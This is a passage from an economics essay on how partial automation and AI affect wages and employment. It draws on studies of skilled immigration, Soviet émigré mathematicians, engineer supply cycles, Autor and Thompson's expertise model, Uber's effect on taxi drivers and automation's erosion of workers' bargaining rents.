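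But it measures a different response, which includes employers giving the cheaper specialists work that other staff used to do, as well as customers buying more of the product. Customers may want few extra scans however cheap they get, while hospitals readily give lower-paid radiologists other tasks. Suppose employers want 23 percent fewer hours at the old pay, as in the table, but respond to cheaper labour with an elasticity of 2. With the doctors' supply elasticity, pay then falls by about 11 percent and employment by about 3 percent. With the average supply elasticity, pay falls by about 6 percent and employment by about 12 percent.

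Under the published elasticities, partial automation does not normally cut pay by 30 percent. A cut that large happens only when customers would buy little more of the product at a lower price, employers can't easily use the specialists for anything else, and either the profession is very closed or neighbouring occupations are in trouble too.

### Computer scientists and skilled visas

Pay can fall through the same mechanism without any software. When more qualified people arrive from abroad, employers will buy all the hours on offer only if pay falls, so immigration is one way to test the mechanism. The comparison isn't exact, since immigrants also bring ideas and start companies, which can raise demand for everyone in the field.

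In the 1990s, US technology firms hired large numbers of foreign computer scientists, many on the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Bound, Khanna and Morales (2017), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.*, modelled the whole US economy, including a positive effect of immigrants on innovation. They fitted the model to data from 1994 to 2001, then ran it again without the immigration.

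Without immigration, computer scientists' wages in 2001 would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher, and 6.1 to 10.8 percent more US workers would have been in the field. According to Fortune (2017), this amounts to 33 to 61 fewer US computer scientists for every 100 foreign ones. Immigration also increased the industry's output, lowered its prices by about 2 percent, which benefited customers, and raised firms' profits substantially.

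The loss therefore fell about twice as heavily on jobs in the field as on pay. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, they imply a supply elasticity of 2.1 to 2.3, almost the same as the German average. In the published version, Bound and colleagues say the missing workers switched to other occupations. Programming required no licence, and in the 1990s people with technical degrees had many other jobs open to them.

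This is a simulation, however, and the response of US workers is part of the model. Bound warns in *Recruitment of foreigners*, an earlier study of the same market, that the predicted effect on wages depends on the elasticities. The agreement with the German figures is reassuring, but an observed fall in pay would be stronger evidence.

In *Immigration in High-Skill Labor Markets*, Borjas found from actual earnings that a 10 percent increase in the supply of people with doctorates, caused by foreign students, lowered the pay of competing workers by 3 to 4 percent. If all the extra doctorate holders found work, this implies that employers' demand for them had an elasticity of between 2 and 3, again close to the figure Böhm and colleagues used.

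About half of the fall in average pay came from an increase in postdoctoral appointments, the low-paid temporary research posts that many scientists take before they get a permanent one. This increase could lower average pay without any cut to professors' salaries, and the loss fell on the newest arrivals in the profession.

### Mathematicians after 1992

A sudden surplus of mathematicians had very different results in academia, where salaries and the number of posts were both hard to change. Decades of near isolation had left Soviet mathematicians strong in fields such as differential equations and weak in others such as statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008 they published 27 papers each, compared with 6.8 for the average American mathematician.

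Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used the fact that Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different fields. They measured how closely the earlier papers of each of 29,392 American mathematicians matched the Soviet mix of fields. Then they compared how careers changed after 1992 for those with a close match and those without, a method called difference-in-differences. Émigrés came to write about 12 percent of US papers in the most Soviet fields and less than 4 percent in the most American ones, so the two groups faced very different competition.

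The number of jobs hardly changed. US mathematics departments that granted doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with PhDs in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 best of these departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Citizens of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe made up 13 percent of newly hired faculty in a 1991–92 survey. Unemployment among new American PhDs reached 12 percent in 1991, which the American Mathematical Society blamed partly on the arrival of highly qualified immigrants.

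Many of the Americans in the affected fields kept working, but at lower-ranked institutions. A mathematician whose work fully matched the Soviet mix of fields was 17 percentage points more likely to change institutions than one whose work was unrelated to it. At universities that later hired an émigré, younger mathematicians were about 10 points more likely to leave, while older ones were no more likely to leave than their peers elsewhere. The movers from those universities went to institutions with 91 percent fewer papers. The gap is so large because the top departments published over 8,000 papers in the period, while those ranked around 200th published about 350.

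Others stopped publishing. Full overlap, on the same measure, raised the chance of stopping in any year by about 50 percent, and roughly tripled it for people in the first ten years of their careers. For more experienced mathematicians, the effect was too small to tell apart from zero. The quarter of American mathematicians with the greatest overlap published about a fifth fewer papers a year in the 1990s than expected from their earlier records.

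Borjas and Doran did not measure pay, so we can't conclude from their study that salaries held up. Still, the pattern fits a setting where universities rarely cut the salaries of current staff and tenure protects the older ones. If pay can't fall and departments have a set number of places, each émigré who takes one leaves one fewer for everybody else. Some people probably also earned less after moving to lower-ranked universities, which tend to pay less.

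Part of the loss came from outside the job market. Mathematicians also competed for journal space with Soviet colleagues who had stayed at home. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, output in the affected fields fell more where more émigrés had settled, but also where mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world. Federal funding for university mathematics declined slightly in real terms during the 1990s.

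*Cognitive Mobility*, by Borjas and Doran, reports that some American mathematicians avoided the competition by moving out of fields that received large numbers of émigrés. This is the easiest way for a specialist to leave a crowded field, because most of their training is still useful.

Borjas and Doran found losses, but among other studies of the arrival or departure of brilliant colleagues, some found benefits for the people around them and others found no significant effect (FREE Policy Briefs, 2014). Even in mathematics, among Americans whose research overlapped heavily with the émigrés', those who wrote papers with an émigré did not suffer the fall in highly cited work that the rest did, though they may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

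### Engineers and the four-year wait

The supply of engineers is more elastic in the long run than in the short run, because a new engineer needs about four years of university. The number who graduate this year depends on what school-leavers thought of engineering four years ago. Kuehn and Salzman explain that firms also can't easily find substitutes for engineering skills, so a rise in demand can push pay up considerably before the extra graduates arrive.

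Freeman described a cycle in the US market from 1948 to 1972 in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976). High starting salaries attract many students, who graduate four years later and drive salaries down. Fewer students then enroll, and four years after that engineers are scarce again.

If the supply elasticity among students is 2 and employers' demand elasticity is 2.5, for example, starting pay 20 percent above normal attracts 44 percent more students than normal. When they graduate, employers hire them all only if starting pay falls to 14 percent below normal. A quarter fewer students than normal then enrol, and four years later pay is 12 percent above normal. Each swing is a little smaller than the one before.

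The model has held up fairly well. Syverson extended it to 1986 in a thesis, and it still tracked enrolment closely, mainly using research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' earnings.

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agree that enrolment is remarkably sensitive to career prospects, but disagree that students look only at today's salaries. A model in which students make some attempt to forecast demand fits their data reasonably well. Such forecasting makes slumps less severe, because students who see one coming stay away early and fewer people graduate into it.

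Supply can also grow quickly once the four years have passed. When oil prices rose and a generation of petroleum engineers retired in the early 2000s, starting salaries jumped, and the number of petroleum engineering graduates from US universities quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. Almost all of the graduates were US students.

According to a National Academies appendix on the cobweb cycle, employers have been able since 1990 to adjust the number of engineers within about a year by hiring from abroad on visas, which makes the cycles faster and the swings in pay smaller.

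Because of this delay, an occupation that software has partly automated can start near the top row of the table and move towards the bottom. In the first years almost nobody has left, and students who enrolled before pay fell are still entering the occupation, so any adjustment falls mostly on pay. Later the classes shrink, people retire, and pay partly recovers as the number of workers falls. In the example with a = 0.4 and η = 0.5, a pay cut of up to 40 percent would shrink to about 10 percent if the software took over no further tasks in the meantime. A radiologist who retires before the classes shrink would miss this recovery.

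## What happens when the machine takes the hardest part of the work?

Until now, the number of people able to do a job could change only slowly, as workers left or students trained. Software can change that number much faster by taking over the part of the job that requires training. People who couldn't do the job before can then do what remains, and pay may fall even if customers buy far more of the product.

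### A ladder of tasks

The economists Autor and Thompson, who compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks, model how this works in *Expertise* (2025). They define expertise as a person's ability to do a particular task, and they place tasks and people on one ladder. A person can do every task up to their own rung and none above it. Each occupation combines tasks from several rungs, and its workers must do all the tasks that machines don't. The lowest tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, need no training.

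Workers must be able to do every task that isn't automated, so only people skilled enough for the hardest remaining task can do the job. Suppose 1,000 people have skill levels spread evenly from 0 to 10, and an occupation has tasks that require levels 0, 4 and 8. Only the 200 people at level 8 or above can do the job. If a machine takes over the level 8 task, the hardest remaining task requires level 4, so 600 people can do the job. If the machine takes over the level 4 task instead, the same 200 people qualify, and each gets more done.

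Expertise raises a worker's pay partly by keeping other people out. When a machine takes over a simple task, experts produce more and face no new competition, so their pay rises. When it takes over the expert task, output per worker also rises, but newcomers can now do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

In the full model, machines take over progressively harder tasks across an economy of many occupations. An occupation's pay keeps rising as long as machines can't do its hardest task. Once they can, pay drops at once to what any untrained worker earns, and employment jumps. Pay is highest just before the drop, so workers get no warning from their pay. The newsletter reader predicted this path for white-collar workers.

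Removing a simple task shuts nobody out of an occupation, because everyone in it could already do the hardest task. The effect is therefore not quite the opposite of removing the hardest task. In the model, employment stays the same and falls only relative to the occupations that have opened up. An actual fall must come from something the model leaves out, probably that some people in these jobs had spent most of their time on the simple tasks and could not do a job made up of the hard ones.

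### The two kinds of clerk

In 1980 inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks. By 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 percent more than inventory clerks.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Accounting clerks, employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
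| Inventory clerks, employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |

Computers took over work that followed fixed rules from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. For accounting clerks, this was mostly the simple part, such as filing and basic arithmetic. They still trace discrepancies and solve problems, which requires some knowledge of accounting. For inventory clerks, it was the hard part. They used to check goods against specifications, compile inventories and work out prices. Scanners and stock systems now do much of this, which leaves the clerks with counting, weighing and shelving.

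The same task can be the hard part of one job and the easy part of another. Proofreading, for example, is a side task for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads can help the professor and hurt the assistant.

Automation's effect on an occupation can also change direction. In their essay on this idea, Autor and Thompson quote an undercover worker at an Amazon warehouse who said in 2013, "we are machines, we are robots." Amazon now wants to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. If robots take over the lifting and shelving, the remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid, but there would be far fewer of them.

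Average real pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter over the same years. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose about 11 percent and inventory clerks' pay fell about 31 percent.

Newcomers alone cannot explain why the number of inventory clerks grew so much. If 13 percent lower pay were the only reason employers hired 175 percent more clerks, the elasticity of demand for clerks would have to be about 7, but published estimates are closer to 2. Demand for the work must also have increased as the economy and online shopping grew.

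Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because computers made bookkeeping so cheap that customers already had all they wanted. But then pay should have fallen too, and it rose. Some of the rise may reflect a change in who does the job. Among all clerical workers, the share with a university degree rose from about 10 percent in 1980 to about 23 percent in 2018.

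### Measuring expertise with rare words

To test the idea on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson needed to measure how much expertise each task requires. They observed that specialists coin short words for things they often discuss, and that other people rarely come across those words. A task whose description contains the word "conduit", for example, probably requires a specialist.

Autor and Thompson's word scores come from a guide for educators that covers 140,000 English words in 60,000 samples of text. A word scores as more expert if it is rare and appears mostly in one subject. "Luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and literature, so it is a weaker sign of expertise. They also adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know, because otherwise "mop" would look like a technical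 term. They averaged the scores over the words in each task and then over the tasks in each occupation.

An electrician scores about 1.3 standard deviations above a proofreader in expertise. An occupation one standard deviation more expert than another paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and about 36 percent more in 2018. Between occupations in the same broad group whose workers have similar education, the difference was 7 percent in 1980 and 13 percent in 2018.

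The measure scores some occupations wrongly. Dental assistants score as more expert than computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Managers score too low because the descriptions of their work are full of vague phrases like "prepare plans".

Autor and Thompson next identified the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They took the 1977 tasks from the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 tasks from its successor, O*NET. Because the two sources almost never describe a task in the same words, Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each description into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. A 1977 task with no close neighbour in 2018 counts as removed, and a 2018 task with no close neighbour in 1977 counts as added. They chose the cut-off distance after checking 600 proposed matches by hand, but some classifications are still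 debatable. For example, file clerks lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computer systems, which could also count as one task done on a new machine.

### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson compared changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment in 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. Each row of the table shows one kind of task change, with the other held constant.

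| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| The number of tasks rises by 10 percent | +3.3% | +14% |

Adding tasks to an occupation raises both pay and employment because there is more work to do, while requiring more expertise raises pay but lowers employment because fewer people can do the work. A one-standard-deviation rise in expertise goes with about 19 percent higher pay. Autor and Thompson also looked at removed tasks separately and found that pay fell in occupations that lost their expert tasks and rose in those that lost their simple ones.

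These are correlations, and a change in pay could have led employers to redesign jobs. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which made up about two-thirds of all the tasks removed, and calculated how the expertise each occupation required would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. This prediction uses only 1977 information, so later changes in pay cannot have influenced it. Pay fell where the routine tasks had been the hard ones and rose by a similar amount where they had been the simple ones.

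For employment, the same test showed no significant effect until Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Machines and imports had wiped out most of the jobs in these four. Dropping them is defensible because the model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but the result then applies only to occupations that survived. The test also leaves out typists and bank tellers, because all of their tasks were routine.

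The effects were also small for most workers. On their own, changes in expertise explain 3.5 percent of the differences in pay growth between occupations and 2.3 percent of the differences in employment growth. Clerical work had the largest average rise in expertise of any broad group, about 0.12 standard deviations over the whole period, which predicts only 2 percent higher pay. A measure based on word counts is bound to be noisy, which makes the estimated effects smaller than the real ones, but correcting for this probably wouldn't make expertise the main cause of changes in pay between 1980 and 2018.

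Autor and Thompson also could not tell how much of the change in an occupation's pay came from changes in existing workers' pay and how much came from changes in who worked there.

### Adding newcomers to the market model

The formula for pay used so far holds the pool of qualified people fixed. To add newcomers, suppose that software multiplies the number of people who can do the job by N, and that the newcomers respond to pay just as the existing workers do. Workers then offer N × w^ε of the old hours, where w is the new pay as a share of the old. Employers want the same number of hours as before at each rate of pay, so pay settles where

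N × w^ε = (1 − a)^(1 − η) × w^(−η)

which gives

w = ((1 − a)^(1 − η) / N)^(1/(ε + η))

Suppose software does 40 percent of the work (a = 0.4), the price elasticity of demand η is 1.5 and the supply elasticity ε is 0.5. If nobody new can enter the occupation, pay rises by 14 percent and employment by 7 percent. If the number of qualified workers doubles, pay falls by 20 percent while employment rises by 79 percent.

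In that second case, customers pay about half the old price and buy three times as much, and the occupation's total earnings rise by 44 percent. But newcomers now work half of the hours. The original workers, some of whom leave or cut their hours, together earn 28 percent less from the occupation than before.

Elastic demand therefore does not guarantee higher pay. With these numbers, a 29 percent increase in the pool cancels the whole pay rise. If the pool doubles, η must be about 2.4 for pay to hold steady. The next table keeps a at 0.4 and ε at 0.5.

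| Price elasticity of demand (η) | Same pool | Pool grows by half | Pool doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | pay −23%, jobs −12% | pay −48%, jobs +8% | pay −61%, jobs +24% |
| 1.5 | pay +14%, jobs +7% | pay −7%, jobs +44% | pay −20%, jobs +79% |
| 2.5 | pay +29%, jobs +14% | pay +13%, jobs +59% | pay +2%, jobs +102% |

The 61 percent pay cut is probably too large. Newcomers stop entering the occupation once pay falls to what they can earn elsewhere. In Autor and Thompson's model, this floor is the pay of untrained workers. If newcomers come from jobs that pay $25 an hour, the floor is far below the pay of a specialist who earns $100 an hour, but much closer to a taxi driver's pay.

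The formula also assumes that newcomers are as productive as the people they join. If each newcomer did half as much work in an hour, doubling the number of workers would have the same effect on pay as a 50% increase in equally productive workers. Some economists' forecasts for AI rely on the same mechanism, assuming that AI makes tasks easier and so lets more people compete for them.

### Taxi drivers

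A taxi driver's expertise used to consist mostly of knowing the streets. Satellite navigation took over this part of the job, and then Uber, which began in San Francisco in 2010, took over finding passengers. Uber also let people drive their own cars without the permits that taxis needed. Most of the largest US cities limit the number of taxis, often by requiring each one to have a medallion, a permit that owners can sell.

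Uber's effect is fairly easy to study because the company reached different cities in different years. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2017) used a census survey of one in every hundred Americans to make a difference-in-differences comparison of the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2009 to 2015. After Uber arrived, the hourly earnings of taxi drivers who worked for a wage fell by about 10 percent relative to cities without Uber. With a separate underlying trend for each city, the estimated loss was about 8 percent and no longer statistically significant.

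Self-employed drivers did better, with hourly earnings up about 10 percent and total hours of work up nearly half, but both estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The self-employed also include the new Uber drivers, who have a passenger in the car for a larger share of their time than traditional taxi drivers do. Their arrival could raise the group's average hourly earnings even if no cab owner earned more.

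The final version of the study, *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018), also estimates that existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent and finds no significant effect on how much they worked. A comparison with bus and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect, led to the same conclusion.

Most taxi drivers, however, were self-employed. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) report that the US taxi and limousine industry had about 42,000 waged drivers and 163,000 self-employed ones in 2010. They used tax records instead of surveys, so they could follow the same people over time. They identified everyone who had driven for a living in both 2009 and 2010 and tracked them through 2016.

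Four years after Uber arrived in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, drivers who had earned at least $12,000 a year before Uber were making about $1,200 a year less than they otherwise would have, a loss of almost 7 percent of their 2010 earnings. Drivers who had earned less than $12,000 lost a little more than $600 a year. By then, they were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to quit in any given year than similar drivers in cities without Uber. The better-paid drivers were no more likely to leave than before.

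The drivers who stayed may also have worked more to limit their loss of earnings. Abraham and colleagues estimate that these drivers drove about 80 more miles a week, using their reported expenses as a rough guide to mileage. If so, earnings per hour fell by more than 7 percent, which would bring the two studies' findings closer together.

The number of self-employed drivers more than tripled between 2013 and 2016. In the formula, with a = 0.4, η = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, a pool three times as large cuts pay by about a third, far more than drivers' pay actually fell. One reason for the gap is that most newcomers drove very little. Three-quarters of those who started in 2016 also had a wage job that year. Another reason is that the app made rides easier to get, which attracted more passengers.

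The part-timers also pulled down the average. After expenses, new drivers earned an average of $7,190 in 2011 and $2,110 in 2016, while the better-paid incumbents lost 7 percent or less.

### Fewer conventional taxi jobs?

It is less clear whether Uber reduced the number of ordinary taxi jobs. Berger and colleagues found no loss. *Spillover Effects of The Gig Economy* (Daniels, 2023), a preliminary draft, found that employment on taxi companies' payrolls fell by nearly 9 percent and hiring by nearly 14 percent after Uber arrived, with no detectable effect on pay. Pay may have held up only because the less productive drivers left.

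The same draft found that Uber raised employment across all industries by 5.5 percent, or 4.8 million jobs, with gains even in manufacturing and utilities. This is hard to believe. More likely, Uber tended to arrive in cities that were growing faster anyway. If so, taxi jobs should have been growing faster in those cities too, and Uber's real effect on them was worse than estimated.

In San Francisco, the average number of rides per taxi fell by 65 percent between 2012 and 2014, according to city figures cited by Berger and colleagues, who stress that nobody has established a direct link with Uber. A taxi with about a third as many rides can still have a driver, so employment figures may miss much of the damage.

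### Navigation or licensing?

These studies measure the effect of Uber, which combined an app for finding passengers with a way around the taxi rules. They don't measure the effect of navigation software, although people often tell the taxi story as one about navigation. The studies compare cities with and without Uber in the same years, and drivers in both kinds of city could buy a satellite navigation device, so the comparison can't detect any loss that navigation caused everywhere.

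The timing suggests that navigation devices alone did not bring in many newcomers. Drivers could buy them years before Uber existed, yet the number of self-employed drivers grew only slowly from 1997 to 2013, then rose sharply as Uber spread. Navigation was probably necessary for that rise, because many part-timers could not have found their way without it, but they also needed a legal way to start and a supply of passengers.

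The best evidence that licensing matters comes from New York. Drivers there had the same phones and app as drivers elsewhere, but to work for Uber they also needed a licence from the city's taxi commission. Getting one required a 24-hour course with an exam, a medical, a drug test and fingerprinting, and the car needed a commercial licence. New drivers entered more slowly than in other cities, and Abraham and colleagues found that existing drivers earned slightly more after Uber arrived. But New York is only one city, and its taxi market is unusual in many ways.

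In other cities that limited taxi numbers, Uber drivers could ignore the limit. Lower earners among the old drivers there lost nothing on average, and higher earners lost about a third as much as in cities without a limit, even though drivers in the limited cities had the most protection to lose. The limits had probably left many people unable to get a cab, so the newcomers could serve them without taking passengers from existing drivers. We can learn little from the earnings figures about what happened to drivers who had bought a medallion, because its resale value can collapse while the yearly income from driving barely changes.

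### How far the taxi case applies to office work

The taxi case is a useful warning for lawyers, accountants and programmers, but their work differs in ways that could make newcomers a smaller or larger threat.

AI does not always take the hardest task. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time for strategy. This makes the job harder to enter and puts the lawyer in a position like the accounting clerk's. A radiologist would be more like the inventory clerk if software made the difficult diagnoses and left the radiologist the routine conversations.

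Checking also matters more in office work than in passenger transport, because passengers know whether they have arrived, while clients often can't tell whether a contract is sound until there is a lawsuit. Autor and Thompson assume that once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. This is a fair assumption for arithmetic but a poor one for software that occasionally makes mistakes only an expert would notice. A general practitioner who reads scans with AI still needs to know when the AI is wrong, and as long as learning to do so takes years of training, the barrier to entry remains. It weakens as the mistakes become rarer, and disappears if the software becomes more reliable than the expert who checks it.

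The idea of a single ladder of skill also fits some occupations better than others. A senior lawyer can do a junior lawyer's work but not a senior programmer's, and neither senior ranks above the other. When software can write competent code, the newcomers to programming may be experts in other fields, such as accountants who build their own tools. They know things a typical programmer doesn't, which makes them stronger competitors than they are in the model.

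Licences can keep the number of qualified workers small whatever the software can do. If the law allows only radiologists to sign off on scans, technicians cannot compete for that work, and the same software that would cut pay by 20 percent in the earlier example raises it by 14 percent. But a licence protects only the activities it covers. Taxi rules did not apply to Uber's drivers in most US cities because they did not count as taxis, though courts in Europe banned or restricted the service. Tax software can similarly get around an accountant's licence by helping people prepare their own returns, so no outsider has to enter the profession.

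Taxi drivers were protected from distant competitors in a way that most office workers are not, because an Uber driver has to be in the same city as the passenger. Abraham and colleagues note that platforms for remote work could create a national or even international labour market, and that the effects on workers could then differ substantially from those they found for taxis. Software could more than double the number of people able to compete with an accountant or a programmer, and many of the new competitors would live in places where $25 an hour is excellent pay.

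## Can pay fall because workers lose bargaining power?

Pay can fall even when customers want as much work as before and no newcomers arrive, if the employer comes to need the worker less. Many skilled workers earn more than they would in their next best job, and an employer can bargain down this extra pay, known as a rent, without losing the worker.

### Where rents come from

Some rents come from knowing one firm well. An engineer who has looked after the same billing system for twelve years is worth much more to the company that runs it than to any other employer. Replacing the engineer would also mean a recruiter's fee, months with the job unfilled and a successor who is slow at first, so the company will pay extra to keep the engineer. Licences create rents by limiting who can do the work, and unions do so by bargaining collectively. Some firms share profits with staff by custom or contract.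 Others pay an "efficiency wage", which is set above the market rate so that staff have something to lose if they slack off or quit.

A simple formula describes how the two sides split the gain from working together:

pay = b + β × (V − F − b)

Here b is the worker's outside option, or what they could earn elsewhere. V is what the worker brings in for the employer, and F is the employer's fallback, or what it would have left without this worker after paying for any replacement. The part in brackets is the surplus, and β (beta) is the worker's share of it.

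Suppose a tax specialist brings in $200,000 a year for an accounting firm and could earn $100,000 elsewhere. Suppose also that the firm would earn nothing from the post without them. If the two sides split the $100,000 surplus evenly, the specialist earns $150,000, of which $50,000 is rent.

Now a vendor offers software that does a poorer version of the specialist's job. It would bring in $170,000 a year and cost $110,000, so the firm could dismiss the specialist and still make $60,000. The surplus shrinks to $40,000 and pay falls to $120,000. At that pay the firm keeps $80,000, which is more than it would make with the software, so it never buys the software. Pay has fallen by 20 percent, but a count of installed systems would miss the software's effect.

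A surplus of applicants works through the outside option. If other firms have plenty of candidates, the specialist might expect only $80,000 elsewhere.

| Situation | Employer's fallback (F) | Outside option (b) | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, few applicants | $0 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Software on offer, not installed | $60,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Surplus of applicants, no software | $0 | $80,000 | $140,000 |
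| Both | $60,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |

The effect of an unused threat depends on how people bargain. In some models, a threat affects pay only if the employer would carry it out. The firm must then end up with at least the $60,000 it could get by using the software, so pay falls only to $140,000. If the software would leave the firm with less than the $50,000 it already keeps, pay would not change.

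Software can also make the specialist more productive, which raises V. If V and F rise by the same amount, pay stays the same and the employer keeps the whole gain.

### Why firms automate high-rent jobs first

Rents also affect which jobs firms automate, because an employer compares the cost of a machine with the full wage, rent included. Suppose a welder could earn $30 an hour in an ordinary job, but a plant pays $40 because of a union contract. If a robot can do the same work for $35 an hour, the plant buys it and saves $5 an hour, while the welder moves to the ordinary job and loses $10 an hour. If the plant had been paying $30, it would have kept the welder.

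Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, build a model of the whole economy on this comparison. They define rent more narrowly than above, leaving out extra pay for specialised skill or for unpleasant work. Among workers of similar age and education, they predict that the lowest-paid lose only what the whole group loses, because they earn no rent. People in the upper middle lose their rents as well, but those at the very top may keep theirs because machines can't do some of the best-paid tasks. Pay within the group therefore becomes more equal while the group falls behind others.

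To test this, they divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants. They then estimated what share of each group's tasks robots, specialised machinery and software took over between 1980 and 2016. For every 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost, its pay fell relative to other groups. The fall was about 16 percent for the group's lower-paid members, 25 to 30 percent between its 70th and 90th percentiles, and about the same at the 99th percentile as at the bottom.

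The better-paid members might have lost more for some reason unrelated to rents, so Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether automation had moved people out of the kinds of jobs that pay rents. They identified these jobs by what similar people earned in different industries and occupations, how much pay people lost when displaced, and how rarely people quit. Their estimates of the rent in automated jobs range from 19 to 45 percent, with a central figure of 35 percent.

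Lost rents account for about a fifth of the relative pay decline among exposed groups, and they lowered the pay of the most exposed groups by roughly 10 percent. Automation cut the real pay of men without a college degree by 8 percent over the period, but the cut would have been 2.4 percent without the lost rents. Lost rents also reduced the average worker's pay gain from automation from 4.5 percent to 0.5 percent.

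These figures depend on the assumption that machines took over only routine tasks, and many of the same workers were losing union protection at the time. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, blames weak pay growth on policy choices, including the decline of unions, rather than technology. The two explanations overlap. According to the OECD's *Automation and occupational wage trends*, pay in highly routine US occupations might have kept up with pay in low-paid ones between 1984 and 2015 if union coverage had not declined. But higher relative pay may increasingly lead to job losses in these occupations.

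In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the rent attached to each job is fixed, so workers lose it only by losing the job. Their estimates therefore don't cover workers who keep their jobs but accept lower pay because the employer could replace them.

### A ceiling on the price of a task

When software can do a task, nobody has much reason to pay a person more than the software costs for the same result. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 an hour and spends 15 hours a week drafting routine contracts and 25 advising clients. Software can now do the drafting a lawyer does in an hour for $10. If the lawyer keeps drafting by hand, those 15 hours bring in $150 instead of $1,500, and weekly income falls from $4,000 to $2,650.

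The lawyer can instead leave the drafting to the software and spend the 15 hours giving more advice, which keeps income at $4,000. If there are no more clients to advise, the price of advice would have to rise to $160 an hour to keep income the same. The price could rise if cheap contracts lead more people to seek advice and few lawyers can give it.

The ceiling is usually somewhat higher than the price of the software, because somebody has to check the result. If a lawyer takes 12 minutes to check an hour's worth of drafting, checking adds $20 and raises the ceiling to $30. Translators who correct machine output under this arrangement are paid a reduced rate. The ceiling falls as the software gets cheaper or its output needs less checking.

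Employers who must pay more than the ceiling tend to buy the machine. Fortune (2026) reports that after Germany introduced a minimum wage in 2015, plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to respond by adopting robots.

The ceiling threatens pay most when it applies to a whole job, because the worker then has no other tasks whose price could rise. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), if pay falls close to the cost of AI, it does so even for the people who keep their jobs.

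### When few employers compete

An employer has market power over its staff if it can pay them less than they bring in without losing many of them. Under the standard rule, the most profitable pay depends on the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, which is the percentage of its staff that it eventually loses if it cuts pay by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 3, the firm makes the most profit by paying about $75 for work that brings in $100. If the elasticity drops to 2, the most profitable pay falls to about $67, which is 11 percent less for the same output.

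A lack of competition among employers can also encourage automation. Suppose a hospital employs ten technicians at $50 an hour and has to offer $52 to attract an eleventh. If it then has to pay the other ten $52 as well, each hour of the eleventh technician's work adds $72 to its costs. Software that does the same work for $65 an hour is cheaper for the hospital, even though the eleventh technician would have worked for $52.

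AI may be weakening competition for workers in the jobs it affects most. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses online résumés and job advertisements to compare US workers in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. At the 90th percentile of exposure, moves directly from one job to another fell by 2.8 percentage points a year relative to the 10th percentile, or 29 percent of their earlier level. Moves into lasting non-employment did not change detectably. Pay for new positions fell in the more exposed jobs, and workers' decisions to leave depended less on how much their employer paid.

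Azar and colleagues used the standard rule to calculate what this implies for pay. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the gap between what workers bring in and what they earn widened by 75 percent. Because the gap started small, this implies a pay cut of only about 6 percent, compared with about 7 percent in the least exposed fifth. So employer power, measured this way, can't explain why pay fell more in the exposed jobs. Azar and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and note that weaker demand for exposed work could produce the same pattern.

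### Does the threat alone lower pay?

The theory of how automation weakens workers' bargaining power is well developed. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2024) models firms that can automate a vacancy instead of filling it. In the model, this option weakens workers in wage negotiations and holds back raises when the economy is strong. The model fits the way US pay and unemployment move over time, but this is not a direct test of what happens in negotiations.

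Arnoud (2019) found in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* that pay in the United States was lower in jobs that machines could do, even where firms had not adopted the machines. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, and experience in an occupation raised pay less when the occupation was under threat of automation. But jobs that machines could do differ from other jobs in many ways that also affect pay, which makes the effect of the threat hard to isolate.

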